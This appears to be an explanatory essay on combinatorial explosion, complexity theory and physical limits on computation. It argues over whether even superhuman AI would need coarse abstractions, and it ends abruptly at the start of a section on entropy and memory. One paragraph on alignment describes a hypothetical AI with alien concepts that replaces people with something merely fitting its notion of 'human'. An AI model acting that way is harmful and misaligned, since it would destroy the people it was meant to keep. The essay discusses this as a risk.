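# Combinatorial explosion, physical limits on computation, and why even superhuman systems would keep coarse abstractions

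## The argument and the terms it uses

Combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of possible states as a system gains parts, and in the number of possible plans as a plan gains steps. A row of 10 light switches has 1,024 settings, a row of 20 has about a million, and a row of 300 has more settings than the observable universe has atoms. As problems grow, the most obvious way to solve them, listing every possibility and picking the best, quickly becomes impractical. Physics also limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of matter, energy and time. Some people conclude from these two facts that no physical learner could work with the world in full detail, and that even a system far more intelligent than any human would have to think in summaries.

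The idea predates modern AI. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in *Systems and Their Informational Measures* (1972). In the 1950s he had built a network of 100 double vacuum tubes and spent two years trying unsuccessfully to understand its behavior. He blamed the quantity of information involved and set out to measure it. Suppose a system has 1,000 variables with two possible values each, and an observer wants to specify which combinations of values the system allows. If each variable's limits are independent of the others, 2,000 bits, or yes-or-no answers, are enough, two per variable. If the variables can constrain one another in any way, the observer may need a separate bit for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits. That far exceeds the physical limit on information processing that Hans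 Bremermann proposed in the 1960s, which Ashby stressed applies to anything made of matter, "whether as computer or brain".

Thomas Fischer (2018), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, reviews the debate that followed and quotes Ashby on a theorist whose resources run out long before the problems do: "What is he to do?" The usual answer is that he should leave things out. The argument for that answer, and for a further conclusion that people often attach to it, has five steps.

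1. The possible states of the world, and the possible plans for acting in it, multiply exponentially as the number of parts or steps rises.
2. The computing that physics allows grows at best polynomially in the long run, and it has a ceiling.
3. So, beyond small cases, no physical system can track every state or search every plan in full detail.
4. So any capable system must use abstractions that lose some of the detail.
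5. The abstractions that are both cheap and accurate are the ones people already use, such as objects, persons and days.

Steps 3 and 4 begin with "so" because they are meant to follow from the steps before them. Step 5 rightly has no "so", because it is a separate claim about which summaries of the world are worth having. Many people accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. This is consistent, because a superhuman system might have to throw away most of the detail in the world and still throw away different detail than people do.

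### States, plans and growth

A system's state space is the set of all configurations it can be in. Fischer gives the example of British traffic lights, which have three lamps, each on or off, and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Only four of these (red, red with amber, green, amber) are used on the road. Many real systems also visit only a small part of their state space, and their parts tend to affect only some of the other parts. Ashby conceded that a cell in the retina, for example, responds to some of its neighbours and not directly to every other cell. The size of a state space is therefore an upper limit on what a learner has to deal with, and the actual amount may be much smaller.

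The number of possible plans grows in the same way. Someone with 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

This kind of growth is exponential, meaning that each extra part or step multiplies the total by a fixed factor. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of the number of parts, such as its square or cube. The difference is hardly noticeable for small systems.

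| Parts (n) | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | about 10³⁰ |
| 300 | 90,000 | 27 million | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Extra computing power helps very little with the last column. If a job takes n³ operations, a computer a million times faster can handle a job 100 times bigger in the same time. If the job takes 2ⁿ operations, the same improvement adds 20 parts, however many there were before. Fischer gives the example of 194 variables with three values each. Testing every combination would take nearly all the data processing that, on Bremermann's figures, a computer with the mass of the Earth could have done since the Earth formed.

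Step 2 concerns the long run, when a computer can add matter only as fast as it can spread through space, which is no faster than light. The exponential growth of computing power over recent decades therefore doesn't contradict it.

### What step 3 leaves possible

Step 3 is about going through all the possibilities, but finding the best one is sometimes much easier. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, an online essay, gives alphabetizing 200 books as an example of an easy task. There are about 10³⁷⁵ ways to order the books, but a good sorting method needs only about 1,500 comparisons to find the right one.

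The essay contrasts this with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of places, and states as fact that finding out whether a given route could be shorter takes exponential time. This is unproven. The problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved even that. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that hardness results concern general methods that must handle arbitrary instances. A courier needs a route through only one town, and its streets may have regularities that make the search easier.

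This doesn't affect step 3, which is only about exhaustive work, but it somewhat weakens step 4. The person sorting the books avoids the explosion without losing any detail, so exhaustive search and lossy summary are not the only two options. Step 4 therefore needs the extra premise that the world as a whole offers no exact shortcut of this kind to a system much smaller than itself. The premise is plausible, and limits on memory support it as strongly as the difficulty of search does. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, another online essay, argues that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than the environment, and so cannot store the environment's full state.

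### Abstraction, coarse and fine, exact and lossy

An abstraction, or summary, is a description that treats many different detailed states as the same. The standard example is a gas. An essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes how one could explain the pressure of air on a wall by tracking every molecule's position and velocity and adding up the collisions. Physicists usually use the ideal gas law instead, which relates pressure to temperature, volume and the amount of gas without describing individual molecules. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so the molecular description requires more than 10²³ numbers, while the gas law requires four.

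Mathematically, an abstraction is a many-to-one map. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives the definition common in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A function φ maps each detailed state in a set S to exactly one abstract state in a set S̄. Each abstract state has at least one detailed state mapped to it, so S̄ cannot be larger than S. For the gas, each detailed state lists where every molecule is and how it is moving, and φ returns a pressure and a temperature. An enormous number of these lists give the same pressure and temperature.

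A coarser abstraction merges a larger number of detailed states than a finer one does. One temperature for a whole room is coarse. A separate temperature for each of a thousand small cubes of air is finer and can reveal a draught, but it takes a thousand times as much memory. Which is better depends on what one wants to know. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* gives the example of a door. Somebody across the room cares whether it is open or closed, a taxi driver on the way to the house does not care even about that, and somebody who examines it with an electron microscope may care about much more detail.

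An exact abstraction drops nothing that the task needs. Swapping two identical oxygen molecules changes nothing about the gas, so a description that ignores which is which is exact for every purpose. A lossy abstraction introduces some error. Pressure and temperature are lossy, but the error is tiny when predicting the force on the container wall, since the average energy per molecule in a litre of air fluctuates by less than one part in a hundred billion. They are nearly useless for predicting where one particular molecule will be a minute from now.

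*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of how an abstraction loses information. It merges two states, 2a and 2b, but 2a leads to state 3 and 2b leads to state 4. Somebody who knows only that the system is in the merged state can't tell what comes next without also knowing how it got there. The merger violates a condition called lumpability, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) sets out. Under this condition, any two detailed states with the same summary must have the same probabilities of moving to each possible next summary. Splitting states up again can always satisfy the condition, but it adds abstract states, and at some point the summary is not much smaller than the detailed description.

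A system that merges only exactly equivalent states may save nothing. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) took existing rules for exact merging, which lose no performance, and loosened them to allow small differences between the states in a group. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests one such rule on a problem with 100 states. The rule compares states by their optimal Q-values, meaning the best total reward obtainable after each available action. With no tolerance, the summary still had 100 states, because no two had identical values. With some tolerance, the number fell, and the loss of performance stayed within a known bound. One small problem proves little by itself, but the reason for the result is general, since two different situations rarely have exactly the same value. This is the best reason for putting the loss of detail into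 step 4.

### The gap between step 4 and step 5

If every capable system must use lossy summaries, the next question is which ones. The best-known argument for step 5 comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Wentworth describes abstraction as summarizing the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away" from it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this sort and that a wide range of minds would converge on roughly the same ones.

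*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* defends the hypothesis with the example of a general-purpose AI that receives a description of every atom in the Solar System and has to predict roughly where the Earth will travel over the next year. The AI could simulate the atoms, but it would do much better to treat the planets as points with mass, as human astronomers do, and would lose hardly any accuracy. In the comments, a reader asks whether a superhuman system might go back to finer descriptions, since small gains in detail could compound when a prediction combines many of them. The author replies that such a system would use finer descriptions alongside the familiar ones, because the familiar ones are already as efficient as they can be for the tasks people use them for. This is convincing for planets but much less clear for diseases or economies, and the author acknowledges that the hypothesis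 depends on assuming that the familiar descriptions are this efficient.

Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, accepts step 4 but not step 5. He argues that any finite brain has to compress the world and treat many different inputs as equivalent, but that a bigger brain could hold more concepts, and different ones. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, whereas artificial neural networks can already contain millions of clusters of activity that look like concepts, most of which no language has a name for. Wolfram leaves open whether these clusters are useful ideas or accidents of compression.

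The abstractions an observer uses also depend on its senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines a person whose only sense is smell, who would presumably divide up the world differently from a sighted person who cannot smell. The essay grants that defenders of the hypothesis would not see this as a counterexample, because they have in mind observers who receive roughly the same information. That reply is fair, but it means step 5 holds only for such observers, and an AI system with unfamiliar instruments may not be one of them.

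### Why the question matters for AI

If a superhuman model's concepts stay near human scales, people may be able to look inside it, find out what it knows, and state goals for it in terms it already uses. Both are harder if its concepts are alien. Wentworth mostly expects human concepts to carry over, while Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly does not. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes how a system with alien concepts might care about keeping "humans" around under its own conception of a human, and then replace people with something that takes fewer resources and fits the conception, but that no person would recognise as human. Shared concepts would not be enough to prevent such outcomes, since somebody would still have to get the system to adopt the right goal, and both Wentworth and Yudkowsky doubt that current training methods can do that reliably.

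## How state spaces and planning problems grow

Step 1 of the argument, that possible states and plans multiply exponentially, follows from arithmetic and is hard to dispute. But a system facing exponentially many possibilities often doesn't have to do an exponential amount of work, though people usually want to conclude from step 1 that it must.

### States, plans and quantum descriptions

A system of n parts that can each take k values has kⁿ possible states, but recording its current state takes only n values. If each cell in a patch of one million light-sensitive cells in the human retina could only be on or off, 125 kilobytes would record the patch's state at a given moment. The number of patterns the patch could show has more than 300,000 digits. That number matters when every pattern needs its own entry, as in a table that stores the best response to each.

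The number of possible plans also multiplies with each added step. If a planning problem or game has an average of b options at each step (its branching factor), there are about bᵈ plans of d steps. A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 80 plies (moves by one player), so there are about 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games. Go has a branching factor of about 250 and games of around 150 plies, which gives about 10³⁶⁰ possible games.

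Chess has perhaps 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, far fewer than the number of possible games, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. A program that recognises a position it has already analysed can skip it without losing anything. If there are few enough positions, this avoids the explosion of plans altogether. Suppose a robot has to cross a warehouse floor of 100 by 100 squares and can move in four directions. There are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible plans of 200 steps, but only 10,000 squares. A program can work outward from the starting square, marking each square with the fewest steps needed to reach it, and find the shortest route in about 40,000 checks.

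If the floor also holds 50 boxes that the robot can push around, the boxes alone have more than 10¹³⁵ possible arrangements, so marking every state is infeasible. Long plans are therefore mostly a problem when the number of states also explodes.

Quantum systems are another source of combinatorial explosion. In classical physics, describing one more particle takes a few more numbers, but in quantum mechanics it multiplies how many numbers are needed. For n particles with two possible measurement results each, such as electrons whose spins point up or down, the joint state assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of results. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing the state of 30 particles takes 17 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and storing the state of 50 takes 18 million gigabytes.

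Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, called this the "exponential wall" and estimated that a computer able to handle a billion parameters could describe only about six electrons this way. In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines wrote that physicists already know the equation that governs everyday matter, but that no computer "existing, or that will ever exist" can solve it accurately for more than about 10 particles.

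Writing out a whole quantum state as a classical list runs into the exponential wall, but some methods don't need the list. Density functional theory, for which Kohn won the Nobel Prize, calculates the lowest energy of a group of electrons from their density, a function of only three coordinates. The theory is exact in principle, though its practical versions are approximate. A quantum computer wouldn't need to list the amplitudes either, because it could put its own parts into the corresponding state. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that such a machine could simulate many quantum systems with effort that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

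### What complexity theorists have proved

Complexity theorists sort problems by how much time or memory the best possible method needs as the problem gets bigger. Four common classes group yes-or-no problems this way. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

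Theorists have known since the 1960s that P and EXPTIME differ. So at least one step in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME must add harder problems, but nobody has proved which one.

Tom Bylander (1994) studied propositional planning, a simple model in which the world is a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true or false. Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. A problem with n facts has 2ⁿ possible states, even if its description fits on a page.

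The same question becomes easy if actions can only make facts true and no action requires a fact to be false. A program can then apply every available action, see which new facts become true, and repeat until nothing changes. With n facts this takes at most n rounds, and the goal is reachable exactly when all its facts are true at the end. The difficulty comes from actions that interfere with each other, as when pushing one box aside blocks the path to another.

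Some problems also have exponentially long solutions. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 64 discs take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. Even a more intelligent player could not use fewer, although the rule for finding the next move is simple enough for a child to learn.

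Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) studied planning when actions have random outcomes. If the agent always knows which state it is in, a computer can find the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in time polynomial in the number of states. If the agent sees only part of the state and has a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

Counting the policies gives some idea of why. An agent that can't see the state has to base each choice on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations and two possible actions at every step, a 5-step policy must cover 31 different histories, and there are about 2 billion such policies. A 10-step policy must cover 1,023 histories, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ such policies. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even after unlimited computing in advance, an agent with polynomial memory and polynomial time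 per step most likely could not follow an optimal policy. This matters for AI because training is a form of computing in advance.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein (1981) proved a stronger result for chess. They generalized the game to an n by n board, with more pieces as the board grows, and showed that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. P and EXPTIME are proven to differ, so every method must take exponential time on some positions. This result depends on games that can last exponentially many moves. If a rule ended every game after a polynomial number of moves, the problem would be in PSPACE and the guarantee would no longer hold. The theorem also does not apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed number of positions, so a finite table of perfect play exists in principle.

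| Problem | Complete for | Must a general method take more than polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess on an n by n board | EXPTIME | Yes, proved |
| Propositional planning | PSPACE | Yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Planning under partial observation, fixed number of steps | PSPACE | Yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Travelling salesman (is there a route shorter than a given length?) | NP | Yes, if P ≠ NP |

### Where P versus NP stands

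Whether P equals NP was still open at the end of November 2026. The theorist Lance Fortnow described settling it as "far out of reach for man or machine" in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Four days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still described it as something AI might solve one day. But AI models had just settled two closely related questions, and one of the answers surprised most of the field.

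3-SAT is the standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, the problem is to find out whether any assignment of values meets them all. Each condition requires at least one of three settings to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers then used the hypothesis for decades to derive the hardness of other problems.

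The exponential time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is roughly 2 raised to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. An Anthropic model had found such an algorithm independently on October 16, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The common statement that NP-complete problems take exponential time is therefore wrong for 3-SAT, the best known of them, at least if "exponential" strictly means 2ᶜⁿ.

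The current algorithm wouldn't save any physical system any work. If the constant were one and the logarithms were to base two, the exponent would be 97% of n for a formula with a million variables and still 67% for one with 10³⁰. The actual algorithm is much worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Somebody may still find a version with better constants.

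The other result points towards hardness. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that this doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because algebraic computations could be much weaker than ordinary ones. A problem that is hard for them may therefore be easy for a normal computer.

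In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that he was 97% confident that P ≠ NP, dropped to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, and rose to 96% after Valiant's conjecture was proved. These small changes seem about right. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists the usual reasons for the belief, written down two years earlier. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems and failed, and a fast algorithm for one would make every problem in NP easy. Those failures are now weaker evidence, because they also seemed to support the exponential time hypothesis, but it would still be astonishing if everything in NP were easy.

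### Worst case and typical case

The theorems about chess and planning concern the worst case, meaning that every method is slow on some instances, though those instances may be rare or contrived.

The difficulty of a randomly generated 3-SAT formula, for example, depends on how many conditions it has per variable. When there are few, nearly every formula has many solutions and a program finds one quickly, while contradictions tend to show up early when there are very many. The hardest formulas cluster around 4.27 conditions per variable, where random formulas switch from nearly always having a solution to nearly never having one.

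Large practical problems can also be much easier than their size suggests. In 2009 David Applegate and colleagues published a proof that they had found the shortest tour through 85,900 points, a travelling salesman problem from chip manufacturing. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. That was enough because the method could rule out enormous groups of tours at once, without simplifying the map or settling for a tour that was merely good.

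Accepting a good plan instead of the best one can make planning easier still. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan for rearranging stacks of blocks is NP-hard. But a planner can put all the out-of-place blocks on the table and then build the required stacks, which never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. That is good enough for most purposes, and although the planner loses some efficiency, it still describes the blocks in full detail.

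Some problems seem to be hard even in typical instances. Cryptographers depend on these, since a cipher that is difficult to break only for a few unusual keys is useless. A system planning against a competent adversary also can't count on facing typical cases, because the adversary gains by steering it into difficult ones. Worst-case theorems can't show whether a superhuman system would mostly face easy or hard problems, because that depends on what it is trying to do and who is trying to stop it.

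### Many possibilities, little work

The main objection to step 1 is that a problem with a huge space of possibilities need not be hard. Sorting the 200 books was easy because each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining orders, and repeated halving quickly shrinks even an enormous number.

The objection applies only in some cases, and two formulas from algebra show how hard it can be to tell which. The determinant of an n by n table of numbers is a sum with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and each column, and half of the terms have a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. For n = 30, each has about 2.7 × 10³² terms.

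The determinant is nevertheless easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so a computer can use this rule to turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries. For n = 30 this takes about 18,000 operations. The permanent has no such rule, and the best known methods need about 2ⁿ steps. Valiant's conjecture, which remains unproven, is that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute it. Counting the terms in the two sums would not reveal that the permanent is so much harder to compute with known methods.

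Claude Shannon used a counting argument in 1949 to show that such shortcuts are rare among all possible rules. A system of n binary parts has 2ⁿ states, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules for assigning yes or no to each state. For n = 10, that is already about 10³⁰⁸ rules. There are far fewer small circuits than rules, so most rules can't have a small circuit. Shannon showed that nearly all of them need a circuit with roughly 2ⁿ/n components. This result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. A world whose laws were picked at random from everything logically possible would almost certainly have no shortcut.

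Nobody thinks the actual world is like that, because forces weaken with distance, the same laws hold everywhere, and most things don't directly affect most other things. Still, Shannon's result is the best reason not to conclude from sorting that a clever enough system could always find a shortcut. Known shortcuts depend on special features of the problems, and a problem without such features may have no shortcut.

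### One trajectory or all of them

Predicting what a system will do can take much less computation than surveying everything it could do. A simulation of 1,000 particles that attract or repel each other in pairs under classical physics has to calculate 499,500 forces at each time step. A million steps therefore take about 5 × 10¹¹ force calculations, which is a small job for a modern graphics card. Doubling the number of particles roughly quadruples the work. If each particle could be in just ten places, the system would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but the simulation passes through only a million of them.

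Chaos makes prediction harder by requiring more precise measurements of the starting state. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by about the same factor every day, so each extra day of forecast requires a fixed number of extra correct digits in the description of that state. Calculating with more digits takes little extra computation, but no instrument measures the position of every molecule to 50 decimal places.

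A real forecaster doesn't know the starting state and has to consider many that fit the measurements. This brings back exponential growth, because a complete probability distribution over 50 yes-or-no variables contains about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each further variable doubles that count.

Even then the forecaster can often avoid the full cost by sampling. Weather services run their models from several dozen slightly different starting points and count how many of the runs produce rain. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the number of runs and hardly at all on the number of variables. With 2,500 independent runs, the sampling error in a probability is typically no more than about one percentage point, whether the model has ten variables or ten billion. (The model itself may of course be wrong.)

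Sampling works poorly for rare events and for working backwards from detailed evidence to its causes. An event with a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ would come up about once in 10¹⁵ runs. A doctor with 40 test results, or an engineer trying to explain a crash from the wreckage, faces the second problem, because hardly any random run will match the evidence. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference of this sort is NP-hard in general.

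Choosing among plans can be just as hard, even for a planner that knows the starting state perfectly. With two options at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ possible futures. Simulating any one of them may take little compute, but the planner has to find the best one, and random sampling gives it only a typical one. A combination lock is the extreme case, because only one combination works and a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Many everyday problems are easier. If good plans are common, or if the planner can improve one part of a plan without disrupting the rest, it can ignore nearly all of the 10¹⁵ futures.

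Quantum systems are an exception to the rule that simulating a single trajectory takes little computation, at least on a classical computer, because describing even one state of n qubits may take 2ⁿ amplitudes. But physicists have much shorter descriptions for many systems whose parts are only weakly entangled, meaning they share few of the correlations peculiar to quantum mechanics.

### The factoring of RSA-896

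The factoring of RSA-896, a record set in September 2026, shows how far an exact method can get in a space too large to search exhaustively. RSA-896 is the 270-digit product of two secret prime numbers, and the company RSA published it as a challenge to find them. The security of RSA encryption depends on this being difficult for larger numbers of the same kind.

The obvious way to factor a number is trial division, which tests possible factors one by one. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, the smaller of which has 135 digits. A program that tried every whole number up to it would have to test about 6 × 10¹³⁴ candidates. At a billion billion divisions per second, that would take about 10⁹⁹ times the age of the universe. Testing only primes would be about 300 times faster, but still far too slow.

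Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, did it in ten days. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used the AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to 1,100 GPUs running for all ten days. Even if each had done 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the total would have been less than 10²⁴ operations.

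The software used the number field sieve, a method that mathematicians developed around 1990. Like several other factoring methods, it looks for two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. N then divides (x − y)(x + y) exactly. Unless N divides one of the two brackets, each bracket shares a factor with N, which Euclid's algorithm finds almost at once.

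The number 1,649 is small enough to factor by hand. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is, since 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and 114 − 80 = 34 must share a factor with 1,649. That factor is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97 without ever trying 17 as a divisor.

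To factor a large number N, a program collects an enormous number of remainders that factor completely into small primes, then uses linear algebra to pick out a set whose product is a square. The number field sieve does this with a second number system linked to the ordinary one, which makes the numbers that have to factor much smaller, so more of them do. The resulting factors of N are exact, and anyone can check them with one multiplication.

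The older quadratic sieve uses the same idea in a simpler form, and measurements of it show how much more slowly computing time grows as a result. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) reports that one program took about 1 processor-core hour to factor a 100-digit number, 41 for a 120-digit number and 1,791 for a 140-digit number. Each additional 20 digits multiplied the computing time by a little over 40, whereas with trial division they would multiply it by 10 billion.

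The growth is still faster than any polynomial. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that RSA-2048, a commonly used size, would be about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the number field sieve. It would be about 10¹⁷³ times harder by trial division. The site describes the 2026 records as "faster engineering, not a math break", which fits, since the method was more than 30 years old. Nobody has proved that a much better method is impossible. Peter Shor found a polynomial-time one in 1994, but it needs a large quantum computer.

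When a problem has no known structure to exploit, the size of the space does determine how much work a search takes. A good symmetric cipher, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key, leaves an attacker with little better to do than try every key. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an RSA key as long as RSA-260, which has 862 bits, is about as hard to break as a symmetric key of only 74 bits. An attacker who knew no number theory would find the RSA key far harder to break than the symmetric one.

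RSA-896 is a problem for any argument that goes from step 1 to the conclusion based on the size of the search space alone. The space was far too big for any physical computer to search exhaustively, but people still found the exact answer. A superhuman system would presumably find exact methods that people have missed, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT suggests that AI models have already begun to do so.

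### What survives of step 1

A system that stores a separate entry for every state, tries every plan or writes out an entire quantum state needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, however intelligent it is. But solving a problem doesn't necessarily require any of these things. For sorting, determinants and a great deal of physics, there are exact methods that need very little computation. For many other problems, theorists have good reasons to think no polynomial-time method exists. For some general families of problems, such as chess on ever larger boards, they have proved that every exact method takes exponential time on some instances.

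The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, that the possibilities multiply exponentially and that only special structure lets a system handle them exactly with much less computation. This premise is still useful. Mathematicians fully know the rules that whole numbers obey, and Weis had every digit of RSA-896 before starting. A system predicting an economy or an epidemic has neither complete rules nor complete data.

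## Physical limits on computation and how far more computing reaches

Step 2 of the argument is that physics lets computing power grow at most polynomially in the long run, and only up to a ceiling. Physicists have worked out limits on how fast a computer can run, how much it can store and how much heat it must produce when it erases data. Real computers are so far from these limits that the limits don't constrain engineers today. But even a computer that reached all of them could search only a short way into most planning problems.

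### Energy and speed

To perform an operation, a computer normally has to change to a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the previous one. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this change takes at least πħ/(2E) seconds. E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Y. Jack Ng gives the following short proof in *Spacetime foam* (2008).

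1. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, with E₀ set to zero. Level n has a share pₙ of the state, and the shares add up to 1.
2. The overlap between the state at time t and the state at the start is a complex number S. Its real part is the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), and its imaginary part is minus the sum of pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). A measurement can reliably tell the two states apart only if S is zero, so both parts must be zero.
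3. For any x of at least zero, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and adding up over all levels gives Re(S) ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im(S).
4. When S is zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, and so t ≥ πħ/2E.

A computer with energy E can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer. If all its mass were available as energy, the computer would have about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, from E = mc², and could perform up to 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors does not change the total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs proportionally slower.

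An ordinary laptop falls far short of this limit, mainly because nearly all of its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles. It also uses an enormous number of electrons to represent each bit. Similarly, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) describes each logic gate as moving millions of electrons. Some quantum computers do run at the limit if one counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out their operations, but that energy is tiny.

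The theorem limits how fast a system passes through distinguishable states. It limits computing speed only if every operation needs a new distinguishable state, and Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this isn't so. Jordan designed a quantum system that lays out a program of G steps along a line and sends a wave, about as wide as the program is long, down it. The wave passes through only about three distinguishable states, however large G is. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the steps still happen in the right order. The ratio of computing speed to energy therefore rises in proportion to G, without limit.

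*Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not limit how fast a computer can run. Nobody knows whether a computer that exploited this could tolerate noise and imperfect parts. Jordan also doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed, because signals travel no faster than light and bits can be packed only so closely. If bits can be no closer than atoms, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, a signal between neighbours takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A kilogram of matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms, so it could perform roughly 3 × 10⁴³ operations per second. For ordinary matter, this limit is stricter than Lloyd's.

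### Bremermann's earlier limit

Ashby relied on an older limit. Gorelik (2009) explains in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* that Hans Bremermann derived it in 1962 by combining the uncertainty relation ΔE·Δt > h, where h is 2π times ħ, with E = Mc². He obtained a maximum of Mc²/h bits per second for a computer of mass M, or about 10⁴⁷ per gram. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation, but the result changes little, since Lloyd's formula gives exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

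Gorelik raises a different objection, that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. A signal needs time to cross the processor, and a processor too small for its mass would collapse into a black hole. Combining these conditions, Gorelik finds that no processor, whatever its mass, can perform more than about 10⁴³ operations per second one after another. On Bremermann's formula, a computer with the mass of the Earth would perform each operation in 10⁻⁷⁵ seconds, far less than the Planck time of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, below which current theories of physics stop working.

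This correction matters for tasks in which each step depends on the last, but not for exhaustive search, because a computer can check many plans at the same time. Lloyd's computer has about 10³¹ bits, each changing about 10¹⁹ times per second, so it can make about 10⁵⁰ changes per second in total without breaking Gorelik's limit.

### Entropy and memory

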